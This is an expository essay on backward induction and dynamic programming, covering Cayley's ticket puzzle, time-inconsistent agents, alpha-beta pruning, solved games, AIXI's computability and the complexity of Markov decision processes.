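# The exponential cost of backward induction, and what idealised agents can still show

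## What backward induction is

Backward induction is a way of solving a decision problem that unfolds over time. It starts by working out what the agent would do at the last choice they could face, then uses that answer to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Game theorists use it to predict play in games where the players move in turn. Economists and statisticians use it on problems with a single decision-maker, which are the simplest place to learn its vocabulary.

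Suppose a student has three days left in town and a bicycle to sell. Each morning one buyer makes an offer, which she accepts or declines. If she declines, another buyer comes the next morning with an offer she cannot foresee. Each day is a *timestep*, a round in which the agent acts once and the environment responds. Accepting and declining are her *actions*. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one timestep, here the current offer and whether she still has the bicycle. The *history* is the sequence of offers and replies up to the present. Two histories can lead to the same state. For example, if she still has the bicycle on Tuesday and is offered £60, the state is the same whether she turned down £40 or £50 on Monday. A *trajectory* is the complete sequence of offers and replies, from the first timestep to the last. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of timesteps over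 which the agent plans, so here T = 3.

The student cannot choose a trajectory directly, because it also depends on what the buyers offer. She can choose a *policy*, a rule specifying what to do in every state or after every history. For example, she might accept £60 or more on the first day, £45 or more on the second, and any offer on the third. A policy and the probabilities of the various offers together determine a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over trajectories, so she can compare policies by comparing their lotteries. Agents are usually assumed to assign a number, called a utility, to each trajectory and to prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its trajectories weighted by their probabilities.

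### The recursion

Backward induction starts with the last action. For every history that could come before it, the agent calculates the expected utility of each available action, marks the best one, and records its expected utility as the history's value. The agent then moves back one timestep and does the same. Actions at this step lead to histories that already have values, so the agent averages those values and need not reconsider the later choice. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, describes the same operation for games as a repeated shortening. The theorist replaces a final decision with the payoff of its best action, treats what remains as a smaller game, and repeats this until a single result is left.

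In symbols, let h be a history, a an action, o the environment's response, P(o | h, a) the probability of that response, and u the utility of a complete trajectory. At the last timestep the value of a history is

V(T, h) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, a) · u(h, a, o)

and at every earlier timestep it is

V(t, h) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, a) · V(t+1, (h, a, o))

where (h, a, o) is the history h with the new action and response added to the end. The policy prescribes, after each history, the action that attains the maximum. If two actions tie, a single agent may take either.

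### A problem with three timesteps

In 1875 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley set a puzzle for readers of the *Educational Times*. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) reprints it. In Cayley's example, a box holds four tickets, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds. A player draws one and looks at it. He may keep it or draw again from the remaining tickets, up to three draws in total, and he receives the value of the last ticket he draws. How much should he expect to win?

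At timestep 1 the player can only draw a ticket. At timesteps 2 and 3 he can either keep the ticket in his hand, which ends the game, or draw another. Backward induction starts at timestep 3, when he has seen two tickets and two remain. A third draw is worth the average of the remaining two.

| First ticket | Second ticket | Still in the box | Worth of a third draw | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
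| 1 | 2 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | draw | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2, 4 | 3 | either | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | keep | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | draw | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 4 | 2.5 | keep | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 3 | 2 | keep | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 4 | 3 | draw | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 4 | 2.5 | draw | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | keep | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | draw | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | either | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | keep | 3 |

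At timestep 2 the player holds only his first ticket, and the last column gives the value of drawing again. If he holds the 1, a second draw is equally likely to be worth 3.5, 3 or 4, an average of 3.5, so he draws. If he holds the 2, the three values are the same and he draws again. If he holds the 3, the values are 3, 2.5 and 4, which average 19/6, or about 3.17. This is slightly more than the 3 he holds, so he draws. If he holds the 4, drawing is worth 2.5, so he keeps his ticket. The value at timestep 1 is therefore (3.5 + 3.5 + 19/6 + 4) / 4 = 85/24, about £3.54, which is Cayley's answer. The player's policy is to keep the first ticket only if it is the 4, and the second if it is the 3 or the 4.

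The case of the 3 separates backward induction from looking one step ahead. A player who treats the next draw as his last compares the 3 in his hand with the average of 1, 2 and 4, which is 7/3, and keeps it. He has overlooked that a bad second ticket would not bind him, because he could draw once more. His expectation over the whole game is £3.50, so the oversight costs him a twenty-fourth of a pound. In some problems this shortcut costs nothing. Ferguson credits Eugene Dynkin with showing in 1963 that, properly interpreted, the secretary problem is one of them. (In that problem an employer sees applicants in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants only the best.)

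### Three agents with a cinema coupon

Cayley's player wants the same thing throughout. An agent with stable preferences who maximises expected utility does equally well by fixing the best policy at the outset or by reconsidering at every draw, because the policy that looked best at the start continues to look best. This no longer holds when preferences shift along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses at length one common pattern, a reversal caused by discounting the future. A person prefers a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, but changes her mind when the small one is near.

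O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of a person who has a coupon to see one film on one of the next four Saturdays. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. But on each Saturday, she counts that day's film at full value and every later film at half.

On the first Saturday, then, the four films are worth 3, 2.5, 4 and 6.5 to the agent. A *resolute* agent picks the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if her preferences change. She waits until the fourth Saturday and sees the film worth 13.

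A *naive* agent makes the same plan but ignores what she will want later. Each week she takes the first step of whatever plan looks best that week and assumes she will carry out the rest. On the first two Saturdays she saves her coupon for the last film. On the third, that week's film is worth 8 to her and the last one 6.5, so she uses the coupon.

The agent who uses backward induction starts with the last Saturday, the fourth, when she would go if she still had the coupon. She would also go on the third, since going is worth 8 to her and waiting is worth 6.5. On the second, going is worth 5, and waiting would get her the third film, which is worth only 4 to her at that point, so she would go. On the first, going is worth 3, and waiting would get her the second film, which is worth only 2.5. She therefore goes on the first Saturday and sees the worst film on the programme.

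O'Donoghue and Rabin call this third agent sophisticated and compare her with the naive one; the resolute agent is an addition to their example. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, treats the person as a series of selves, one for each period, who play a game against one another. To match this, the formula for V must be changed so that the agent predicts each later choice using the preferences she will have then, but judges where that choice leads using the preferences she has now. An agent who looked only one step ahead would also go on the first Saturday, because she would compare 3 with 2.5 and ignore the last two films.

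Foresight can also help. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's reversed version of the example, the same person can see every film but one, because she must give up one Saturday to write a report. The naive agent puts the report off until the last week and misses the best film. The backward-inducting agent foresees this delay and writes the report in the second week, as a resolute agent would plan to do from the start.

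Philosophers dispute whether anyone can be resolute. The standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is that describing an agent as acting against her preferences for the sake of an old plan strains the meaning of "preference". If she cares about keeping to her plans, the description of the outcomes should include that concern, and she is then following her preferences. Defenders of resolute choice mostly had in mind a narrower case than the coupon, in which agents violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that a preference between two lotteries should survive mixing both with the same third lottery. Agents who violate it can depart from their own plans without any change of taste. *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz, 2020) defends a policy between the two, "wise choice", which allows the rational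 action at a late stage to depend on what the agent did, or might have done, earlier. Backward induction also has critics as a standard of rationality, but it is still a well-defined way to choose.

### Where the method came from

Histories of backward induction usually start with Cayley's solution. Ferguson disputes the popular claim that Cayley was working on the secretary problem, because Cayley's player collects the value of his ticket, whereas in a secretary problem only an applicant's rank counts. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found no backward induction in Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess, which often gets the credit for bringing the method to games. Zermelo wanted to know how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win. He argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a player who met the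 same position twice could have played the first time as he did the second. Schwalbe and Walker think that the first proof by backward induction in game theory is probably the one in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, coined the term "dynamic programming" in 1950 for the recursive process of backward induction, according to *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018). Pierre Massé had by then applied the idea to hydroelectric reservoirs, and Abraham Wald to statistical decisions. The term now often refers to a more efficient form of the method that solves each state once per timestep and reuses the answer.

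### The method and the agent that uses it

None of these calculations depended on who did them. In Cayley's puzzle a theorist can settle sixteen decisions on paper, twelve at timestep 3 and four at timestep 2, and then hand the policy to a player who has never heard of backward induction. But an agent that uses backward induction must do the work itself, either at every decision or once in advance for every history that might arise, remembering the results. A course text from the University of Queensland gives the method as a program of about twenty lines, which calls itself on each action available in each state it reaches and stops only at the endings. The program can be written in an afternoon, but running it can take a great deal of computation. Even for noughts and crosses, the full tree is too large for the text to display.

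A theorist can also take shortcuts that the program lacks. In one of Kamiński's examples, two players take turns naming a number, each going at most ten higher than the last, and the first to reach 100 wins. Whoever says 89 can win, because the opponent must answer with a number from 90 to 99, which puts 100 within reach. By the same reasoning, whoever says 78 can go on to say 89, and the pattern continues down through 67 and 56 to 1, so the first player can win by starting with 1. A few subtractions show what a backward-inducting player would do, even though the game can go in too many ways for anyone to search the whole tree.

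An *ideal agent* carries out backward induction exactly, with no limits on its computation, memory or time. Every physical agent has such limits and is therefore a *bounded agent*. On a branching tree the work multiplies with each further timestep, so over a long horizon the ideal agent's problem is *intractable*, meaning that it is solvable in principle but takes more computation than any physical agent will have. Theorists still reason about the ideal agent, chiefly to learn what an agent with given preferences has an *incentive* to do. An agent has an incentive to do something if, by its own beliefs and preferences, doing it would lead to an outcome it prefers. The sophisticated coupon-holder, for instance, has an incentive to commit herself on the first Saturday, because a binding promise to wait for the last film is worth 6.5 to her and going now is worth 3. She can work that out over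 four Saturdays, but no physical agent could do the same kind of calculation over a long enough horizon with chance at every step. This raises the question of what we can learn about bounded agents from the ideal agent's incentives.

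## How the work grows with the number of timesteps

Cayley's puzzle fits on a page because each draw removes a ticket from the box. Even if the player never stops early, the tickets can come out in only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. Most decision problems do not shrink like this. A driver crossing a city may have as many roads to choose from at the tenth junction as at the first, and the traffic on them may be just as hard to predict.

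### Counting the endpoints

From here on, let a be the number of actions open to the agent at each timestep and o the number of different observations that may follow. One timestep can then go in a × o ways. Each of these is a new history, from which the next timestep can again go in a × o ways, so after T timesteps the tree has

(ao)ᵀ endpoints.

Each endpoint is a complete trajectory, and backward induction looks up the utility of every one. It also chooses an action after every shorter history, but there are far fewer of these, so the endpoints account for nearly all the work. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, give the same count for this calculation, which computer scientists call expectimax because it alternates between taking expectations and maxima. They describe the cost as "unacceptable for all but tiny values" of the horizon.

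Suppose the driver can take one of four roads at each junction and then meets one of five levels of traffic, so that ao = 20. To convert the number of endpoints into a running time, we need a processing speed. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, measured a modified version of Edax, a program for the board game Othello, at about 12 million positions per second per gigahertz per processor core. At that rate, a 28-core machine running at 3 gigahertz processes about a billion positions a second. If an endpoint of the driver's tree takes no longer to process than an Othello position, the times are as follows.

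| Timesteps | Endpoints | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 millionths of a second |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,000 years |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 billion years |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10⁶⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁴⁸ years |

A faster machine extends the horizon only slightly, because every extra timestep multiplies the work by 20. A machine that is a million times faster adds only log(10⁶)/log(20), or about 4.6, timesteps. In the 2.8 hours that the original machine takes to compute ten timesteps, the faster one can compute fourteen. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the driver could plan one more junction ahead about every eight and a half years.

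Reducing the number of branches helps more than extra speed, because it multiplies the reachable horizon, while extra speed only adds to it. If the driver could ignore half the combinations of road and traffic, leaving ten per timestep, she could plan about 30 per cent further in the same time, whatever her machine. The count above treats every history as a separate case, so she could do better still if her route to a junction didn't matter and she could merge all the routes that lead there.

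### Time and memory

The calculation needs an enormous amount of time but very little memory. A program can search the tree *depth-first*, which means it follows one trajectory to its end, records the utility, then steps back to the last timestep and tries the next observation. Once it has tried all five observations that can follow an action, it keeps the average utility and discards the individual values. Once it has compared all four actions, it keeps the value of the best one and steps back again. At any moment it stores only the current history, plus a running average and the best value so far for each timestep, so memory grows in proportion to T. With 20 timesteps the program needs 20 such records, though it would take 3.3 billion years to finish. The short program in the Queensland course text works this way. The table for Cayley's puzzle instead lists every case at timestep 3 before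 moving back to timestep 2. On the driver's tree, a table like that would grow as fast as the tree itself.

Memory becomes a problem again if the agent wants to write down the finished policy. The driver needs only one instruction for each sequence of traffic reports, because the policy and the reports together determine which roads she has taken. But there are still 5 possible sequences after one timestep, 25 after two, and so on. Over 20 timesteps the policy has about 2.4 × 10¹³ entries, or roughly six terabytes at two bits each. Over 50 timesteps it has about 2 × 10³⁴ entries.

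She can avoid storing the policy by working out only her next action and starting again at the next junction. All the later calculations together add only about 5 per cent to the first, because each covers one timestep fewer and is a twentieth the size of the one before. With ten timesteps to go, the machine runs for 2.8 hours. At the next junction it runs for about eight and a half minutes, and at the one after that for 26 seconds.

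Programs that play games perfectly often mix the two approaches. Takizawa's Othello player looks up its moves in a stored table while more than 36 squares are empty, then searches afresh at every turn. Stored solutions can be large even for small games. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a paper on Othello played on a smaller 6 × 6 board, reports a solution file of 97,252,321 records, including some that a single policy would not need. The paper's goal is a program that also exploits its opponent's mistakes, which Takizawa's player is not guaranteed to do.

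### What backward induction saves

Even with numbers this large, backward induction takes far less computation than the most obvious alternative, which is to list every policy, work out the lottery that each one produces, and pick the best.

With three timesteps, the driver's policy needs one instruction for the first junction, 5 for the second (one for each level of traffic she may have met) and 25 for the third. That makes 31 decision points with four possible actions at each, so she has 4³¹ policies to compare, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. At a billion policies a second, this would take her about 146 years. At a billion endpoints a second, backward induction evaluates all 8,000 endpoints in 8 millionths of a second and arrives at the same policy or one just as good. Adding a fourth timestep raises the number of policies to about 8 × 10⁹³ and the number of endpoints to 160,000. The number of policies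 is doubly exponential in the horizon because its exponent grows exponentially, whereas the number of endpoints is only exponential.

Settling each decision separately reduces the work. The driver's best action after heavy traffic on the first road does not depend on what she would have done after light traffic, so she can find the best action in each case without trying every combination of the two. The total work is then the sum of the work for each decision, rather than the product. This relies on the independence axiom. For an agent that violates it, the best overall plan may include an action that looks second-best when considered alone, so finding that plan may require comparing whole policies.

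### Alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game the environment's response is the opponent's move, and the opponent picks whatever is worst for the player. This makes it possible to reduce the work further. Suppose White has examined one move fully and found that it guarantees her at least a draw. If she then finds that Black has a winning reply to a second move, she can drop that move without looking at Black's other replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this test throughout the tree and finds the same value as the full search. It is named after the two numbers the program tracks, alpha, the best result White can already force, and beta, the best Black can already force.

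How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. Let n be the number of moves in each position and d the number of moves the program looks ahead, counting White's and Black's separately. The full tree has nᵈ endpoints. Alpha-beta visits all of them in the worst case and, if d is even, 2√(nᵈ) − 1 of them in the best case. Pearl credits this lower bound to Slagle and Dixon in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*.

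To prove the value of a position, the program must show that White can get at least that much and that Black can hold her to it. The proof for White needs only one good move at each of her turns, but must cover every reply by Black. It therefore branches at only half the turns, so its number of endpoints is the square root of the full tree's, √(nᵈ). The proof for Black has the same structure with the roles exchanged. The two proofs share one line, in which both players make their best moves, and the formula subtracts 1 so that this line isn't counted twice.

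Taking the square root of the number of endpoints is equivalent to halving the depth, so at best alpha-beta roughly doubles how far a program can look ahead in a given time. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, so a full tree eight single moves deep has about 2.25 trillion endpoints. A perfectly ordered alpha-beta search examines only 3,001,249 of them. In the time the full search takes to look eight moves ahead, the perfectly ordered search could look fifteen moves ahead.

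To order moves perfectly, a program would have to know the best moves before it searched for them. Pearl analysed trees with random values at the endpoints, where there is no clue to which move to try first, and found that alpha-beta then extends the search depth by a factor of only about 4/3. Move ordering works better in real games. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong programs for chess, Othello and checkers. When the programs could drop a position early and had searched it deeply, the first move they tried was enough to do so over 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Near the endpoints, where most of the positions lie, the figure fell to about 90 per cent, and to 75 per cent for the Othello program. Overall, the programs searched trees within a small factor of the best case as researchers usually calculate it. Plaat and colleagues also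 showed that a still smaller search is possible, because one refutation of a bad move may need less searching than another. Finding the smallest possible search would itself take too much computation.

The driver gains much less from this idea because she has no opponent choosing the worst reply for her. A road's value is an average over every level of traffic, so one bad possibility does not determine it. She can rule out a road early only if she knows limits on how good or bad the remaining possibilities could be.

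### Which games have exact solutions

A timestep in a game is a move and the opponent's reply. Chess has about 35 moves in each position, so it has about 35 × 35 = 1,225 branches per timestep, and a game of 40 timesteps can go in about 10¹²³ ways. Even perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave around 10⁶² endpoints. Go on the full board has about 250 moves in each position and lasts around 211 single moves, so there are more than 10⁵⁰⁵ possible games.

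Researchers distinguish several senses of "solving" a game. An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the result of perfect play from the start, without necessarily showing how to achieve it. A *weak* solution also supplies a practical strategy for achieving that result from the start. A *strong* solution gives the result from every position that could arise. The sizes below are rough estimates, except those for noughts and crosses and the number of positions in Connect Four.

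| Game | Possible games | Positions | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 255,168 | 5,478 | strong: a draw |
| Connect Four | 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10¹² | strong: a win for the first player |
| Checkers | 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ | weak (2007): a draw |
| Othello | 10⁵⁸ | 10²⁸ | weak (2023): a draw |
| Chess | 10¹²³ | 10⁴⁴ | none, except for endings with up to seven pieces |
| Go | 10⁵⁰⁵ | 10¹⁷⁰ | none, except on small boards |

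Takizawa's solution of Othello shows how far exact methods can now reach. He listed every position that can arise after ten discs have been added, leaving 50 squares empty. Counting mirror images and rotations as one, 2,958,551 of these positions have a legal move. He then picked out 2,587 whose values would together prove that the game is a draw. To find those values, his programs solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. At his measured speed, this would take a single 3-gigahertz core about 1,300 years, so he used a supercomputer. Perfect pruning of 10⁵⁸ possible games would still leave about 10²⁹ endpoints, far more than the number of positions he examined. Other savings must account for the difference, including the merging of identical positions reached by different orders of moves.

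Merging is difficult in Go under a rule called positional superko, which bans any move that recreates a board from earlier in the game. Two games can reach the same board but have different legal moves because their pasts differ, so a program can no longer safely reuse a result from one in the other. On a 4 × 4 board, an earlier solver took 3.3 seconds with a simpler repetition rule and 1.1 hours with a version of superko. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved a condition under which such reuse is safe. If White has a proven win from some board, the proof still holds after a different past as long as White never needs to create a board that has already occurred. The full theorem adds conditions on Black's banned moves and on earlier captures. Their program solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes, compared with 5.25 hours for the previous best, and established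 superko values for 23 further boards, the largest of which have 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board.

The result on one of these boards also depends on the rule. With best play on the 4 × 7 board, Black wins by 28 points under the simpler rule and by 12 under superko.

One-player games with an element of chance are closer to the driver's problem. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) gives a strong solution for a small version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile appears at random after each move.

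### Intractable and incomputable

The count (ao)ᵀ in backward induction grows exponentially with the horizon. Computer scientists more often compare the work with the length of the problem's written description, and the two measures can give different growth rates. Suppose someone gives the driver her whole tree in writing, with a probability on every branch and a utility at every endpoint. For ten timesteps, the description has over ten trillion entries. Backward induction uses each entry about once, so the work is proportional to the length of the description even though it is exponential in the horizon.

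The work can also be large when there is only one timestep. An engineer must choose a setting for a panel of 100 on/off switches, and a short formula gives the utility of each setting. The description fits on a page, but she has 2¹⁰⁰ actions to compare, or about 10³⁰. Each extra switch doubles the work and adds only a line to the description. Neither example proves that the work is unavoidable, because the counts measure the work of checking every case, and a particular problem may have a shortcut, as Kamiński's race to 100 does.

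The driver and the engineer would both get their answer if they could wait long enough, but *AIXI*, an ideal learning agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, would not. Unlike the driver, who knows how likely each level of traffic is, AIXI starts without knowing what its environment is like. It therefore gives some weight to every environment in a vast class that includes all those a computer program could simulate. It revises the weights as observations arrive and chooses its actions by expectimax on the resulting mixture. No program can calculate that mixture exactly, because no general method can determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce a given output and which will run forever without producing it.

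Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, determined how uncomputable AIXI is. Some quantities that no program can compute are still *limit computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that approach the right one, although nobody can tell when they are close. AIXI with an infinite horizon, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. One obstacle is that, although the agent may take either of two equally good actions, detecting the tie can require comparing their values to infinitely many decimal places. The other is that the original formula for long-run value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI becomes limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates values recursively, one timestep at a time.

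If the agent's lifetime is fixed in advance, there are only finitely many different policies, so the best one is a finite table and some program prints it. But no single program prints the right table for every lifetime.

Leike and Hutter hold that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to guide practical research. Backward induction over a finite horizon easily meets this standard when the probabilities and utilities are known fractions, because a program can calculate the exact answer and stop. The standard does not limit how long the program may run, so even the calculation for the driver with 50 junctions ahead of her meets it, although her machine would need 3.6 × 10⁴⁸ years to choose the first road.

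## When the exponential growth can be avoided

If two routes bring the driver to the same junction in the same traffic, the same roads lie ahead, and she needs to decide only once which road to take. In some problems, reusing decisions in this way removes the exponential growth.

### Solving each state once

Suppose the city has 200 junctions. The state is the junction the driver has reached and the level of traffic she met on the way there, which makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 states. She can forget how she reached a state if the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and her action, and if her utility for a trajectory is a sum of rewards, one per timestep, each of which depends only on the state and action at that timestep. Computer scientists call this a *Markov decision process*. If she wants to spend as little time driving as possible, for instance, each reward is minus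 the number of minutes she expects the next road to take. The minutes she has already spent lower her utility by the same amount whatever she does next, so they don't affect her choice.

Let x be an action, r(s, x) the reward for taking it in state s, and P(s′ | s, x) the probability that state s′ follows. The most she can expect to collect from timestep t onwards is

V(t, s) = maxₓ [ r(s, x) + Σ P(s′ | s, x) · V(t+1, s′) ]

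where the sum runs over the states that may follow. The algorithm fills in a table of these values, starting from the end:

1. Set V(T+1, s) to zero for every state, because nothing remains to collect after the last timestep.
2. At the last timestep, work out the bracket for every action in every state. For each state, store the largest result and the action that gives it.
3. Move back one timestep and do the same with the values just stored, until timestep 1 is complete.

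This is dynamic programming. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, call it value iteration. If there are S states, the table has T × S entries. Each entry compares a actions and averages over the o states that may follow each one, so the whole calculation takes

T × S × a × o evaluations.

For the driver with 50 timesteps, that is 50 × 1,000 × 4 × 5, or one million, compared with 1.1 × 10⁶⁵ endpoints in the tree. Her machine finishes in a thousandth of a second, and doubling the horizon only doubles the work. The policy is also smaller, with 50,000 entries that fit in about 12 kilobytes. A policy with a separate entry for every sequence of traffic reports has about 2 × 10³⁴ entries.

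Cayley's puzzle shows the same saving on a small scale. The value of a third draw depends only on which two tickets are still in the box, so the twelve rows of the table need only six averages.

### When there are too many states to list

Now suppose that any of 100 streets in the city may open or close while she drives. A state must record whether each one is open, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, before she counts junctions. At 20 evaluations per state, a single timestep would take her machine 800 trillion years. Each additional street doubles the size of the table, though it adds only one line to the description of the problem. Bellman called this the *curse of dimensionality*. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that it still restricts exact dynamic programming to problems that are small or can be made small.

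She can leave out the states she cannot reach. If she knows which streets are open when she sets off, at most 20 states can follow the first timestep, at most 400 the second, and so on. So dynamic programming on the reachable states never has to solve more cases than there are histories in the tree. But it will have to solve almost as many if different histories rarely lead to the same pattern of closures.

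A problem with many variables can still be small if many of its states can be treated as one. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) describes a player with ten coins who can toss one at a time. A sentence is enough to describe the game, but a full table needs 1,024 states and over ten million probabilities. Suppose we add a prize of one pound for each coin that shows heads at the end. The player then only needs to know how many coins show heads, so 11 cases replace the 1,024 states. With 100 coins, there would be 101 cases instead of about 10³⁰. The driver's states can't be grouped this way if each street matters to her differently.

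### Hidden information

So far the driver has always known the state. If she can't see which streets are open, the problem is *partially observable*, and she has to infer the state from what she has observed. Different histories may lead her to different conclusions about the same junction, so she needs to carry forward her *belief*, a probability for each possible state. She can merge two histories if they leave her at the same junction with the same belief, so the amount of computation depends on how many different beliefs she might reach.

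Sometimes many sequences of observations lead to the same belief and can be merged. Suppose that a bridge is either open all day or closed all day, and that the radio reports on it at every timestep, with each report independently wrong one time in five. The agent's belief then depends only on how many reports said "open". After 50 reports there are 51 possible counts, compared with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sequences. But if the bridge can open and close during the day, recent reports are better evidence of its current state than old ones, so their order matters. Almost every sequence may then leave her with a different belief, in which case merging saves very little computation.

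### Preferences about the past

The second assumption, about the driver's preferences, can fail even when she sees everything. Some agents, including those in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work, have preferences over whole trajectories, and these preferences need not be sums of rewards. For example, the driver might want to have passed a chemist's on her way home. Two histories that end at the same junction then can't be treated as the same state if only one of them passed a chemist's. Adding one bit to the state to record whether she has passed one fixes this, but doubles the number of states.

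The price depends on how much of the past she has to remember:

| What the driver wants | What she must remember | Evaluations | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| to lose as little time as possible | nothing | 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| to pass the chemist's | one bit | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |
| to be home within an hour | minutes used so far, from 0 to 60 | 61 million | 0.06 seconds |
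| to pass as many as possible of 30 landmarks | 30 bits, one per landmark | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| a route she likes, with no pattern to her likes | every road taken, 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

In the last row, she gives each complete route its own utility. With four roads at each of 50 junctions, there are 4⁵⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, routes. She can't infer anything about one route's utility from another's, so she has to check them all, even though traffic no longer matters to her. Her problem is as large as the engineer's panel of 100 switches, because choosing one of four roads at a junction is equivalent to setting two switches.

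In general, an agent may merge two histories of the same length if both leave it with the same available actions, the same probability of each response to those actions, and the same ranking of the lotteries over what could follow. The superko rule in Go breaks the first condition, because it forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. Hidden information can break the second, and preferences about the past can break the third.

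### What every possible method must cost

Complexity theorists look for limits that hold for every possible method. They sort yes/no questions into classes by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the question's written description. A question belongs to *P* if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. It belongs to *PSPACE* if some algorithm answers it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and to *EXPTIME* if some algorithm answers it in exponential time. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, which contains P. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, but nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

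A question is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for one complete question would therefore give a fast algorithm for every question in the class.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that finding the best policy is P-complete when the problem description lists every state and the agent can see the current one. Dynamic programming was already known to solve this problem in polynomial time over a finite horizon. P-completeness means that spreading the work over many processors is unlikely to make it much faster.

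Chance causes this, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that deterministic problems can be solved very fast in parallel. Without chance, a planner can find the best two-timestep route between every pair of states, join these into the best four-timestep routes, then eight, and so on. About six rounds of joining cover 50 timesteps. The driver can't plan this way because where she will be halfway depends partly on the traffic, so she can't choose a midpoint and be sure of reaching it.

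If the agent does not see the state, the same problem becomes complete for PSPACE. It is no harder than PSPACE because a search that follows one history at a time, as the depth-first program does, needs little memory. The problem needs more than polynomial time if and only if PSPACE is larger than P, which nearly all theorists believe but no one has proved. Even a proof would not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial and faster than exponential.

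Compact descriptions have a similar effect. Deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected reward takes polynomial time if the description lists the states, but it is at least as hard as anything in PSPACE if the description uses yes/no variables. Liberatore explains that the work in the first case looks small only relative to the long description, as with the driver's written-out tree. He also proved that some compactly described problems have no best policy with a description short enough for the agent to store, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between P and PSPACE, has only a few distinct levels.

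Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, classified many more variants. They call the best policy "provably not computable" in polynomial time if the agent lacks full information or the description is very compact. This needs no unproved assumption if the policy must list an action for every history, as the driver's did, because the policy may then be exponentially long and no algorithm can print it in polynomial time. A yes/no question about how good the best policy is can be answered without printing the policy, so the claim that this takes more than polynomial time again depends on the unproved assumption that some PSPACE problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

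Accepting a policy that is only close to the best does not generally remove the difficulty. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no polynomial-time algorithm for several variants with hidden states can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. Some of these results are unconditional, and others rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP. An agent could also consider only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of these is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE, so it is probably easier than the full problem but still at least as hard as any problem in NP.

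### Exponential in the digits of T

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's result for visible states assumes that the horizon is not much larger than the rest of the problem. Balaji and colleagues settled the case of a vast horizon, which Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open three decades earlier. Balaji and colleagues considered a problem whose input is a list of states with their probabilities and rewards, a horizon written in binary, and one action. They proved that deciding whether that action is a best first action is EXPTIME-complete. Since EXPTIME has been proved to be larger than P, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem.

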